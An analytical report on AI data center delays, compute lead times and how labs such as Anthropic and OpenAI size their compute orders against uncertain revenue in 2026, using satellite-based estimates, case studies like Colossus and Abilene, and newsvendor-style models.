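In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of the US data centers due that year were at risk of finishing at least three months late. *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), in.gr's Greek account of the report, describes how SynMax produced the figure. SynMax used satellite images to see how far each site had got, from clearing the land to laying the foundations, and estimated a finishing date from the usual pace of such projects. The benchmarks for that pace came from IIR Energy, a research company that tracks public statements and permits and interviews people on site.

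The largest example was a site in Shackelford County, Texas, where Vantage Data Centers is constructing buildings that Oracle will equip for OpenAI. The plan is for ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts. By early April workers had cleared land for six buildings, but only one showed signs of construction. SynMax estimated that the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2027. It also found one building under construction at another OpenAI site, in Milam County, Texas, which has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

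The companies denied that they were late. OpenAI said that construction was going to plan and would speed up. Oracle said that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule. SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, said that its site was on course to be one of the fastest of its kind. But more than a dozen industry executives told the Financial Times that large sites were running late because of permits and shortages of workers, power and equipment.

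The denials only partly contradict the images. Vantage had promised only the first of the ten buildings in Shackelford County for the second half of 2026, and SynMax's earliest date was within that period. If the buildings are of equal size, Vantage could keep its promise by delivering just 0.14 of the 1.4 gigawatts. The images are good evidence of what had happened by April, but the forecast assumes that builders will work at the usual pace after that. SynMax also has a commercial interest in the subject because it markets its data to investors, as in its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026).

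SynMax also found that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun their foundations, according to Infocom. These projects may still be on time. Each building takes 12 to 18 months, so a data center due in December 2027 could start between June and December 2026.

Other estimates for 2026 are similar or higher. In February, Sightline Climate said that up to half of the world's projects due that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity had been announced but showed no sign of construction, and at the usual building times hardly any of it could open before 2027. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gave the same upper limit for delays. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, looked at 250 projects of more than 100 megawatts announced between 2021 and 2024 and expects about half to be late or never built.

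Some delays had causes other than power. Fermi, a company with a large site in Texas, planned to have 1.1 gigawatts running by the end of 2026. By April it had given up that target and still lacked a main tenant. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) cites an estimate by Cleanview that even if Fermi found a tenant in April, the first buildings would open in May 2027 at the earliest. In October, Hindustan Times reported that the developers TeraWulf and Cipher had slightly extended their schedules for sites meant for Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and Fluidstack had changed the design.

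### Projects that stopped altogether

The Financial Times reported that by October 2026 RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, had found at least 47 large US data centers that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. RegLayer called the number conservative because it had looked only at the largest projects. In the same month, analysts at the investment research company Bernstein estimated that only about 35% of the planned US capacity was credible. Dollar totals appear in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*, and STL Partners research reported by The News International.

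| Source | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| RegLayer | At least 47 projects in 2026 | Largest US projects, whether delayed, withdrawn or blocked |
| Bernstein | 35% credible | All planned US projects, in the analysts' judgment |
| TechRadar | $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | Projects canceled or delayed |
| McLaren | $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Planned investment halted |
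| STL Partners | $77 billion in the US, $42 billion in Europe | Projects canceled or delayed by public opposition |

These numbers don't establish a trend. The fall from $130 billion to $64 billion isn't evidence of improvement, because the first figure includes delays and the second covers investment that had stopped. McLaren's headline is that cancellations doubled. RegLayer's count of 47 includes both projects that are a few months late and projects that will never be built, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of large projects.

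Although Bernstein's estimate rests on judgment, it is more useful for forecasting compute because it shows why announcements shouldn't simply be added up. Crosier and colleagues cite plans for about 100 gigawatts of data centers in Texas, but ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, forecast in 2025 that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency would add only 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031. The two figures come from different dates and some of the plans may run beyond 2031, so the match with Bernstein's 35% is partly luck. Still, a takeoff model that counted every announced gigawatt would probably overstate the pipeline several times over.

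A canceled project does not always mean less compute, because the company may build elsewhere and the chips it ordered can go to another site. The loss is larger when the developer has spent years in the queue for power and has to start again. A developer that delivers late can also lose its customer, since some contracts allow the customer to cancel.

### Whether power or chips were the bottleneck

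In January 2026, C.C. Wei quoted a cloud company as saying that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not electricity. Wei added that TSMC had itself looked into the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems, and that everything was fine so far.

Three months later, SynMax and the executives interviewed by the Financial Times described a serious shortage of power, workers and equipment. By October, Microsoft had trimmed its spending plan because outside capacity was arriving late, so at least one cloud company was waiting for data centers as well as chips.

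The date explains part of the disagreement. A cloud company that planned its power five or six years before January 2026 did so in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It could hardly have foreseen how much power AI would need, but it already had a place in the queue, and that power was arriving just as chips ran short. A company that asked for more power in 2023, after the boom had begun, would get it between mid-2025 and 2028 if it waited two and a half to five years. As the older connections fill up, power could become a tighter limit than chips, even for the companies that planned ahead.

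The main constraint on new capacity also differs between companies. If a cloud company with empty, powered halls had received 10% more chips in January, it could have installed them within weeks. OpenAI could not have used more chips in Shackelford County in April, because there was no finished building to put them in. Newer companies tend to be in OpenAI's position. Nscale, a neocloud founded in 2024, had 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. SB Energy had not completed a single data center by October. Both need land, power, buildings and money as well as chips, and more of just one would not help them much.

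The best way to power a data center also depends on its location. Maine and upstate New York are both poor places for solar power. Newkirk and colleagues find that the grid is the best option in Maine because connections there are the fastest in the country. In upstate New York, the wait for a grid connection is so long that solar panels and batteries are the better option despite the weather. A company in a region where regulators refuse new connections may have no use for extra chips at any price.

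Worldwide, the evidence suggests that chip supply will limit new computing capacity in 2027 more than power or data centers will. NVIDIA expects demand to exceed its supply, and its customers have presumably considered where to put the chips, though they may be too optimistic about their building sites. NVIDIA's newer systems also cost more per gigawatt, so its revenue could grow fast even if the chips it sells need only slightly more new power than the previous year's.

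If so, local power shortages mostly determine which companies get the chips, and chip production determines how many chips there are. This holds only while enough data centers with power are ready somewhere. If many sites were late at once, finished chips would pile up. A rise in NVIDIA's inventory like the one in 2026, but without a product launch to explain it, would suggest that power and buildings had become the limit.

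## How the separate delays combine

A data center needs power, a building and chips before it can operate. The total wait is the longest of the three delays if a company orders everything at once, and the sum of all three if it orders each only after the previous one has arrived. For a one-gigawatt site, the difference can be two and a half years.

### Ordering together or in turn

Let $P$, $B$ and $C$ be the lead times for power, building and chips. Let $I$ be the time needed to install and test the chips, which can start only when the other three are ready. The total wait is then:

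$$T_{\text{together}} = \max(P, B, C) + I \qquad\qquad T_{\text{in turn}} = P + B + C + I$$

Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a one-gigawatt site. Power takes 30 months, the shortest typical wait for a grid connection. The building takes 18 months, the chips 12 and installation 1. For simplicity, the whole gigawatt opens on one day.

| Step | Everything ordered in January 2027 | Each ordered after the last arrives |
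|---|---|---|
| Power arrives | July 2029 | July 2029 |
| Building is ready | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| Chips arrive | January 2028 | January 2032 |
| Site opens | August 2029 | February 2032 |
| Total wait | 31 months | 61 months |

If the company orders everything at the same time, getting power six months sooner moves the opening date to February 2029, but getting the chips six months sooner does not change it. Once power takes less than 18 months, the building becomes the slowest input, so getting power even sooner does not help.

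Real projects fall in between, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, a lender might release the construction money only when the utility approves the connection. If the approval comes 18 months in, the building is ready in January 2030 and the site opens a month later, 37 months after the start.

Ordering everything in January 2027 is also wasteful, since the chips would sit without power for 18 months. The company could instead start the building in January 2028 and order the chips that July, so that everything is ready in July 2029. NVIDIA estimates that a gigawatt costs about $60 billion, including $40 billion for its own equipment. The company can therefore wait until July 2028 to decide on about two-thirds of the spending, when it will have 18 months more revenue data than it had when it asked for power.

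This schedule leaves no slack. If power, building and chips each have an 80% chance of being ready by July 2029, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready on time is only 51%. If the company had ordered everything in January 2027, only power would be at much risk of being late, and the chance of having all three on time would be close to 80%. In a shortage, a company that waits until July 2028 to order chips may also find that other buyers have reserved them all.

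### Why larger surprises take longer

A lab that sells much more than it forecast will first look for the quickest source of extra compute. It can rent chips that are already running, or move some of its own from research to serving customers. Next it can install chips in empty buildings that already have power, and after that it needs new sites. The quick sources are small, so the more sales exceed the forecast, the more the lab has to use slower ones.

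Suppose a lab can rent 0.3 gigawatts within a month and find ready buildings for another 0.7 gigawatts. As in the example above, the ready buildings take 13 months to fill and new sites take 31 months.

| Extra compute needed | Rented | In ready buildings | On new sites | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW | None | None | 1 month |
| 1 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.7 GW | None | 9 months |
| 5 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.7 GW | 4 GW | 27 months |

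Five gigawatts is a lot of unplanned capacity for one lab to find. NVIDIA expects the neoclouds it supplies to have a combined 8 gigawatts installed at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

The times in the table apply when only one lab has underestimated demand. If every lab has, nobody has spare chips to rent out, the ready buildings fill up quickly and the chip lines have no room for more orders. The industry then has to wait for more chip production. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes three to five years to reach full output. The same extra gigawatt can therefore take a month or several years, depending on how many other companies want one.

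Epoch AI also estimated lead times by the size of the investment: almost none for renting up to $30 million of compute, about half a year for buying up to $1 billion of chips, and one to two years for a $3 billion data center. Larger investments plausibly take longer, but in 2026 a lab rented far more than $30 million of compute at short notice.

### Anthropic's rental from SpaceX

Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold per year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at a rate of 80 times per year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Usage therefore roughly tripled that quarter, when the company had prepared for a rise of about 80%. Anthropic ran short of compute and limited how much its customers could use.

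In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. (SpaceX had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, in February.) Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company would get more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 NVIDIA chips within the month. Anthropic doubled one of the main usage limits for paying customers on the day of the announcement.

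According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal covers about 325,000 chips, some of them at SpaceX's newer site, Colossus 2. That is about $5.30 per chip per hour, more than twice the $2.40 an hour that an H100 cost in May 2025. The comparison is rough because some of the chips may be newer and more powerful, but Anthropic probably paid extra to get capacity sooner.

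The deal moved compute from one lab to another and added no chips to the world's total. It increased the amount of useful computing only if Anthropic kept the chips busier than SpaceX would have. That is possible, since SpaceX told investors it still had enough capacity for its own models, which it was training at Colossus 2.

Anthropic can also lose this compute quickly, because after the first three months either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can then take the chips back for its own work, and Anthropic can stop paying if its sales fall.

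Anthropic's larger purchases arrive later. The same announcement mentions nearly 1 gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026 and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom that will start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic signed these contracts at different times, so the dates don't give exact lead times.

### What existed before Colossus's 122 days

Colossus 1 is also the best-known example of fast construction. SpaceX says the first group of chips was online in 122 days, while a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site takes about two years. According to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months. He decided xAI had no time to construct a building, so he looked for a vacant factory in good condition, and xAI found one that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux.

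The 122 days therefore exclude the construction of the building's shell. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, reports that a holding company bought the factory in December 2023, six months before the public announcement, and that the site already had an 8-megawatt electricity supply. It concludes that xAI had been building for those six months. This is doubtful because the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, named the property company Phoenix Investors as the building's owner, and a landlord may buy a factory long before its tenant starts work.

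Eight megawatts was far too little, so xAI ran its chips on temporary gas turbines. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that the first phase reached full operation in May 2025, when it began drawing 150 megawatts from the grid through a new substation. This was 11 months after the announcement. According to the newsletter, the substation was complete by August 2024, so it may have been finished for months before it could deliver the full supply. Mathews (2025) reported that in January 2025 the head of the Memphis utility was still warning about "the physical realities of what our utility system can provide".

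Colossus also needed more than 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that buyers of tens of thousands of chips usually waited about half a year at the time, which is longer than 122 days. Either xAI had reserved chips before the 122 days began, or it got them ahead of other customers, who then had to wait longer.

SpaceX says the first chips at Colossus 2 were online even faster, in 91 days. The grid could not supply that site in time either, and Scientific American reports that the company brought in portable gas turbines. Other developers can do the same only while they can rent turbines and find a community that will tolerate them.

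### Abilene, one building at a time

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a more typical large project. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the schedule from satellite images, official filings and company statements. Crusoe began clearing land at the end of May 2024.

| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing | Time since land clearing |
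|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 16 months |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 19 months |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 24 months |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 27 months |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 29 months |

The November date is the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from how long an earlier building took. Including cooling and other uses, the whole campus draws about 1.2 gigawatts.

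Abilene's lead time was 16 months for the first building and 29 months for the last, with an average of about 24 months when weighted by megawatts. A forecaster who counts the whole campus from its opening day therefore counts the compute too early, and one who waits until it is complete counts most of it too late. Overlapping the construction of the eight buildings saved years, since building them one after another at 16 months each would have taken more than ten years.

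Crusoe had a head start on power because the site's 200-megawatt substation dates from 2022, two years before work on the data center began. That substation could supply the first two buildings, but the other six needed a much larger one, which was still unfinished in January 2026.

The project came fairly close to its schedule. DatacenterDynamics reported that Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete all eight by mid-2026. Oracle began delivering chips in June 2025, so the first building may have had power on time, but it needed about three more months to reach full operation. The whole campus was roughly four months late. Companies can also announce computing capacity before it is ready. Crusoe (2025) declared the first phase "up and running" on 30 September, although satellite images from that week suggest workers had finished only one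 of its two buildings.

### Land and power without a customer

Someone can start the slow steps before a lab knows it needs them, as the Abilene substation shows. In the earlier example, if a developer had applied for power in January 2025 and started construction a year later, the site would be ready in July 2027. A lab that noticed new demand in January 2027 could order chips at once and open in February 2028, after 13 months instead of 31. Power and construction would take as long as before, but they would have started earlier because the developer acted on its own forecast.

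Until a customer signs, the developer and its investors carry the risk that the forecast is wrong. A take-or-pay lease passes most of that risk to the customer, though lenders and guarantors still lose money if the customer cannot pay.

A customer can also withdraw before it signs for a later phase. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The first building there should open by mid-2027, according to Converge Digest. Crusoe found a replacement easily because demand was strong. If OpenAI had withdrawn because sales were falling across the industry, Crusoe might have had to keep the land and look for a tenant.

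NVIDIA has taken on some of this risk. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts at a campus in Portsmouth, where OpenAI will use the chips. NVIDIA's revenue guarantees also let neoclouds borrow without having a single long-term customer for a whole data center, which lenders normally want.

NVIDIA considers its risk limited because other customers could use the same machines. This argument is good if one lab fails while the others keep growing, as the Microsoft deal illustrates, but much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because the replacement customers would also have too much compute.

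Preparing sites in advance is still less risky than stockpiling chips. NVIDIA's figures put everything except its own equipment at about a third of a site's cost. NVIDIA also expects the Portsmouth site to last 20 years and house several generations of chips, whereas unused chips soon have to compete with better ones.

### What adds compute to the world

Many methods that shorten one company's wait for computing capacity do little to shorten the wait for the industry as a whole. For example, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 and Microsoft's takeover of the Abilene site mainly changed who would use the capacity.

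Old factories, temporary turbines and sites prepared in advance can increase the world's compute only if finished chips would otherwise have waited for a site or power. That is less likely in 2027, when chips will probably be scarcer than sites and power.

Producing more chips would add to total computing capacity, but it takes the longest to arrange. The industry may therefore need four years to meet demand that a single lab could meet in a month by renting compute.

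### Which purchases take one to three years

People who follow the industry often say that compute takes one to three years to arrive. This fits some purchases much better than others.

| Purchase | Time from order to use | Compared with one to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running elsewhere | Weeks | Much faster |
| New chips for a ready building | About 8–13 months | At the lower end or faster |
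| New campus with early power in place | 16 months for the first building, 2–3 years for all | Fits |
| New campus that must join the grid queue | 2.5–5 years | At the upper end or slower |
| Chips from a new factory | 2–3 years for the first, 3–5 for full output | Mostly slower |

The other Stargate sites support the figure for a whole campus. Epoch AI listed five that began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and expected all of them to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after they started. The identical end dates suggest that the forecast is rough. The first buildings should open well before the campuses are complete.

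Anthropic's practice of buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead also falls within the range. But 12 to 18 months would hardly be enough for a cloud company to find land, get power and build a large campus. Anthropic can probably buy this late because its suppliers started the slower steps earlier, based on their own forecasts.

One to three years from order to use is therefore a reasonable figure for a large purchase by a single company, if others have already begun to expand the power supply and chip production. The total lag is some months longer. For a surprise that affects every lab at once, three to five years is more realistic, unless chip manufacturers had already started to expand, as TSMC had by 2026.

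## Ordering compute on a forecast of revenue

A lab that buys compute one to three years ahead has to guess how much revenue it will have when the compute arrives. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a timing error of one year makes an otherwise correct forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

### Why Amodei would not buy $1 trillion of compute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his approach to this problem in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His argument has four premises:

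1. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue.
2. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that rate it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.
3. It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have in 2027.
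4. Anthropic must pay for the compute even if the revenue comes late. Buying $1 trillion of compute a year would mean owing $5 trillion, because Amodei assumed a five-year commitment.

Amodei concluded that he could not place the trillion-dollar order. He said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or growing tenfold a year late, would also ruin the company. He therefore bought enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers.

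The $800 billion example is weaker than the other two. Revenue 20% below forecast would ruin only a company that had planned to spend all of its forecast revenue on compute. If Anthropic had ordered $600 billion of compute and kept the rest as a margin, it could have paid the bill. But no realistic margin would cover the shortfall in the other two examples, where fivefold growth brings revenue to only $250 billion by the end of 2027 and a year's delay leaves it at $100 billion.

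The danger comes from the growth rate. If revenue grows by a factor of $G$ each year, a one-year delay divides the revenue a lab expected by $G$. A lab growing by 50% a year would still have two-thirds of the revenue it expected, so a 40% margin would be enough for it to survive.

The fourth premise also holds for most of Anthropic's contracts. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend was non-cancellable or owed regardless of use.

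### Profit when demand beats the forecast

Amodei also gave a simplified example of how a lab makes a profit. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to serve customers and half to train new models. The $50 billion spent on serving supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab has $50 billion left after paying for all its compute.

The lab chooses its total compute in advance, but demand determines how the lab divides it. The table extends the example to other levels of demand, assuming $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute used to serve customers.

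| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | –$40 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

A lab that underestimates demand therefore makes more profit but has less compute for research. If it overestimates demand, it has plenty of compute for research but may lose money. In this example, the lab makes a loss only if revenue is more than a third below the forecast. That buffer is small when nobody knows whether revenue will grow fivefold or tenfold, though it would be comfortable in most industries.

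Patel objected that the share reserved for research is not fixed at half, and that a lab should spend more on it and forgo the profit if AI progress is fast. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion improves the model only a little, and the extra $20 billion might earn more elsewhere.

The example shows that a lab can become profitable simply because it ordered too little compute. It doesn't establish that labs will stay profitable, because it assumes customers will keep paying three times what it costs to serve them. As Patel pointed out, they will pay that much only while the lab's model is better than the alternatives.

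### Patel's objection to the caution

Amodei thought there was about an even chance that within one to three years AI would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners. Patel could not reconcile this forecast with buying compute cautiously. He reasoned that human wages total around $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do the same work would be worth trillions. If existing companies were slow to use it, the AI systems could start their own companies or do AI research for the lab.

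Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in revenue. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years after the country of geniuses, or conceivably five, because new products take time to reach people. The COVID vaccines took a year and a half to distribute. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spreads more slowly through large companies than among individual programmers, because the companies' lawyers and security staff have to approve it.

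He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 anyway. He estimated that the industry was adding 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that annual additions would triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, the industry would be spending trillions annually by 2028 or 2029. Patel noted that these figures were for the whole industry and that he had asked about Anthropic.

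Amodei's reply shows that his two positions are compatible. A company with fixed bills must forecast when customers will pay, and it can be confident about what AI will be able to do without knowing that date. Judging how much caution is right would require his probabilities for different revenue dates, along with Anthropic's margins and cash, which he didn't give.

It also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because the lab's own AI research does not depend on outside customers. Amodei answered that $1 trillion of compute a year might not be much more useful than $300 billion. Patel said it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. But even if the research is worth more than the compute costs, the lab needs cash to pay its suppliers, so Patel's argument works only if investors will fund the lab until the research brings in revenue.

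Investors were willing to put up a lot of money in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Its stock market listing in November raised a further $81.3 billion, according to the analyst Nick Patience. These sums are large compared with Anthropic's compute bills so far, but they would not have covered the gap between a $1 trillion bill and $100 billion of revenue.

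### How much a buyer should order

The newsvendor rule, a standard result in operations research, gives the best order when demand is uncertain. Its name comes from a seller who must buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Let $p$ be the revenue from a unit of compute that customers use, and $c$ the cost of a unit whether or not they use it. If $D$ is demand and $Q$ is the order, the buyer maximizes average profit by choosing $Q$ so that:

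$$P(D \le Q) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

One more unit of compute costs $c$ whether or not it is used, and brings in $p$ only if demand is high enough to use it. The buyer should keep adding units until $p$ times the chance of using the next one has fallen to $c$.

At a 60% margin, $c$ is 40% of $p$, so the buyer orders up to the 60th percentile of demand. Suppose a lab's median forecast is 10 gigawatts, with about a one-in-six chance that demand is below 5 and the same chance that it is above 20. If the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve, the 60th percentile is 11.9 gigawatts. A lab that orders this much has a 40% chance of running short, because avoiding those shortages would cost more in idle compute than it would save.

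| Margin | Percentile of demand | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33rd | 7.4 GW |
| 60% | 60th | 11.9 GW |
| 85% | 85th | 20.5 GW |

The lowest margin in the table matches the adjusted gross margin that The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports for OpenAI in 2025. The highest is Tom's Hardware's estimate of the share of revenue Anthropic kept in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. Neither lab should put these figures directly into the rule, because they are averages over compute that customers already use, and the next customers might pay less.

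The simple rule also assumes that unused compute is worthless, but a lab can use it for research or rent it out. If a spare unit is worth $s$, the percentile becomes $(p-c)/(p-s)$. With a 60% margin and spare compute worth half its cost, the lab should order up to the 75th percentile, or 16 gigawatts. Patel in effect claimed that $s$ is very high. If spare compute were always worth what it cost, the lab should buy all it could get. If returns diminish, as Amodei argued, $s$ falls as the lab buys more.

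### How the risk of bankruptcy lowers the order

The rule maximizes average profit, which is the wrong aim for a company that might not survive a bad year. Suppose Amodei's two growth rates are equally likely, so revenue at the end of 2027 could be $250 billion or $1 trillion, and compute costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue.

| Compute ordered | Profit if demand is $250 billion | Profit if demand is $1 trillion | Average |
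|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| $400 billion | –$150 billion | $600 billion | $225 billion |

The newsvendor rule favors the larger order. But a company that could not cover a $150 billion loss would have a 50% chance of going bankrupt if it placed that order, and bankruptcy would also wipe out its later profits. It should place the smaller order unless the larger one would bring it more than those later profits are worth.

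A lab can allow for this by limiting its order to what it could pay for in a bad year. If it has cash $M$ and accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of running out of money, the limit is:

$$Q \le \frac{pD_\varepsilon + M}{c}$$

Here $D_\varepsilon$ is the level that demand has a probability $\varepsilon$ of falling below. In the ten-gigawatt example, suppose a gigawatt costs $12 billion a year and brings in $30 billion if customers use it. There is a 1% chance that demand is below 2 gigawatts, and 2 gigawatts would bring in $60 billion. With that revenue and $20 billion in cash, a lab could pay for 6.7 gigawatts, so it should order that instead of 11.9. It would run short of capacity about 70% of the time. It would need about $83 billion in cash to order the full 11.9 safely.

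This covers a single year and leaves out research and salaries. A five-year commitment is riskier if demand stays low, but less wasteful if growth is only late, because customers will eventually need the idle compute. A company with large profits elsewhere, such as Amazon or Alphabet, can also take more risk when ordering compute, because it could survive a mistake that would bankrupt a lab. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic with these two companies, which were planning 2026 capex of $200 billion and up to $185 billion respectively.

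### Anthropic's underestimate in 2026

The first-quarter growth rate of 80 times a year, which led Anthropic to rent Colossus 1, was far above even its most optimistic scenario of tenfold growth, according to Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede* (2026). (Some press reports mistook this rate for a forecast for all of 2026.)

The table compares Anthropic's revenue with steady tenfold growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Daily Tribune's *Anthropic chases more computing muscle* (2026) gives the starting point and the April figure, and Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* gives the February and May figures. The last row is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports, which is about 1% below Anthropic's own figure.

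| 2026 | Tenfold growth | Actual revenue, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| February | $12 billion | $14 billion |
| April | $18 billion | Over $30 billion |
| May | $21 billion | Over $47 billion |
| Third quarter | $38 billion | $67 billion |

In May, Anthropic's revenue was more than twice what its most optimistic scenario had projected, but that lead then began to shrink. Revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, a rate that would multiply it between four and five times in a year. If that pace continued through 2027, annualized revenue would reach about $520 billion. Amodei was therefore probably right to refuse the trillion-dollar order, even though the compute he did buy turned out to be too little for early 2026.

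The shortage first affected customers through usage limits and unreliable service. Formosa Deportiva's *Director ejecutivo antropico dice que el crecimiento de 80 veces*, a copy of a CNBC report, cites Anthropic's admission in April that demand had strained its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. The SpaceX rental helped but did not end the problem. Patience cites a November survey by the research company Futurum in which limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures include limits set by customers' subscription plans, which a heavy user can reach even when the lab has spare compute.

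Anthropic could have raised prices until demand matched capacity, but the cost of using its models fell in September. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of lower prices and greater efficiency. The efficiency freed some compute, and competition probably explains part of the price cut. Mowshowitz notes that several Claude models had disappointed users, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

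Margins still rose sharply. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing costs and payments to sales partners reduced this to 66 cents. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic had reportedly told investors in 2025 not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, according to Augment Pulse. The early profit is what we would expect from Amodei's example if a lab had underestimated demand.

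But the shortage did not leave a smaller share of compute for research, although his example also predicts that it would. The share that served customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Anthropic instead earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, up from $1.14. The example assumes this ratio is constant, so it would badly underestimate the revenue a lab can earn before new compute arrives.

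Anthropic also bought compute in a hurry. Its agreements with SpaceX have grown to about $3.1 billion a month, with full delivery expected in December 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on short-term compute at $5.0 billion in one quarter, more than half of its total compute spending in the first six months of the year.

Anthropic's long-term minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew almost fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. Its annualized revenue grew by a similar factor over the same period, so Anthropic seems to have raised its orders roughly in proportion to its sales.

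These orders will pay off only if growth continues. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At the ratio of revenue to compute spending in Amodei's profit example, Anthropic would need about $155 billion of annual revenue to support that cost, 2.3 times its third-quarter pace. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its margins may shrink if the hardware arrives before the revenue does.

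### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has announced a series of spending totals that seem to fall by more than half and then rise again.

| Date | Planned spending on compute |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion through 2030 |
| July 2026, investor presentation | $856 billion |

The first two figures come from Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026), the third from Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, and the last from Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

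Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, describes the $600 billion as less than half of what OpenAI had originally promised to spend. But OpenAI may not have cut its planned capacity. In an internal memo from the spring, it still planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025. If its capacity grows by the same percentage each year, it will use about 51 gigawatt-years of compute over the five years. At Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $510–765 billion, a range that includes the $600 billion. The original $1.4 trillion was for developing the whole 30 gigawatts, much of which OpenAI would still be paying for after 2030.

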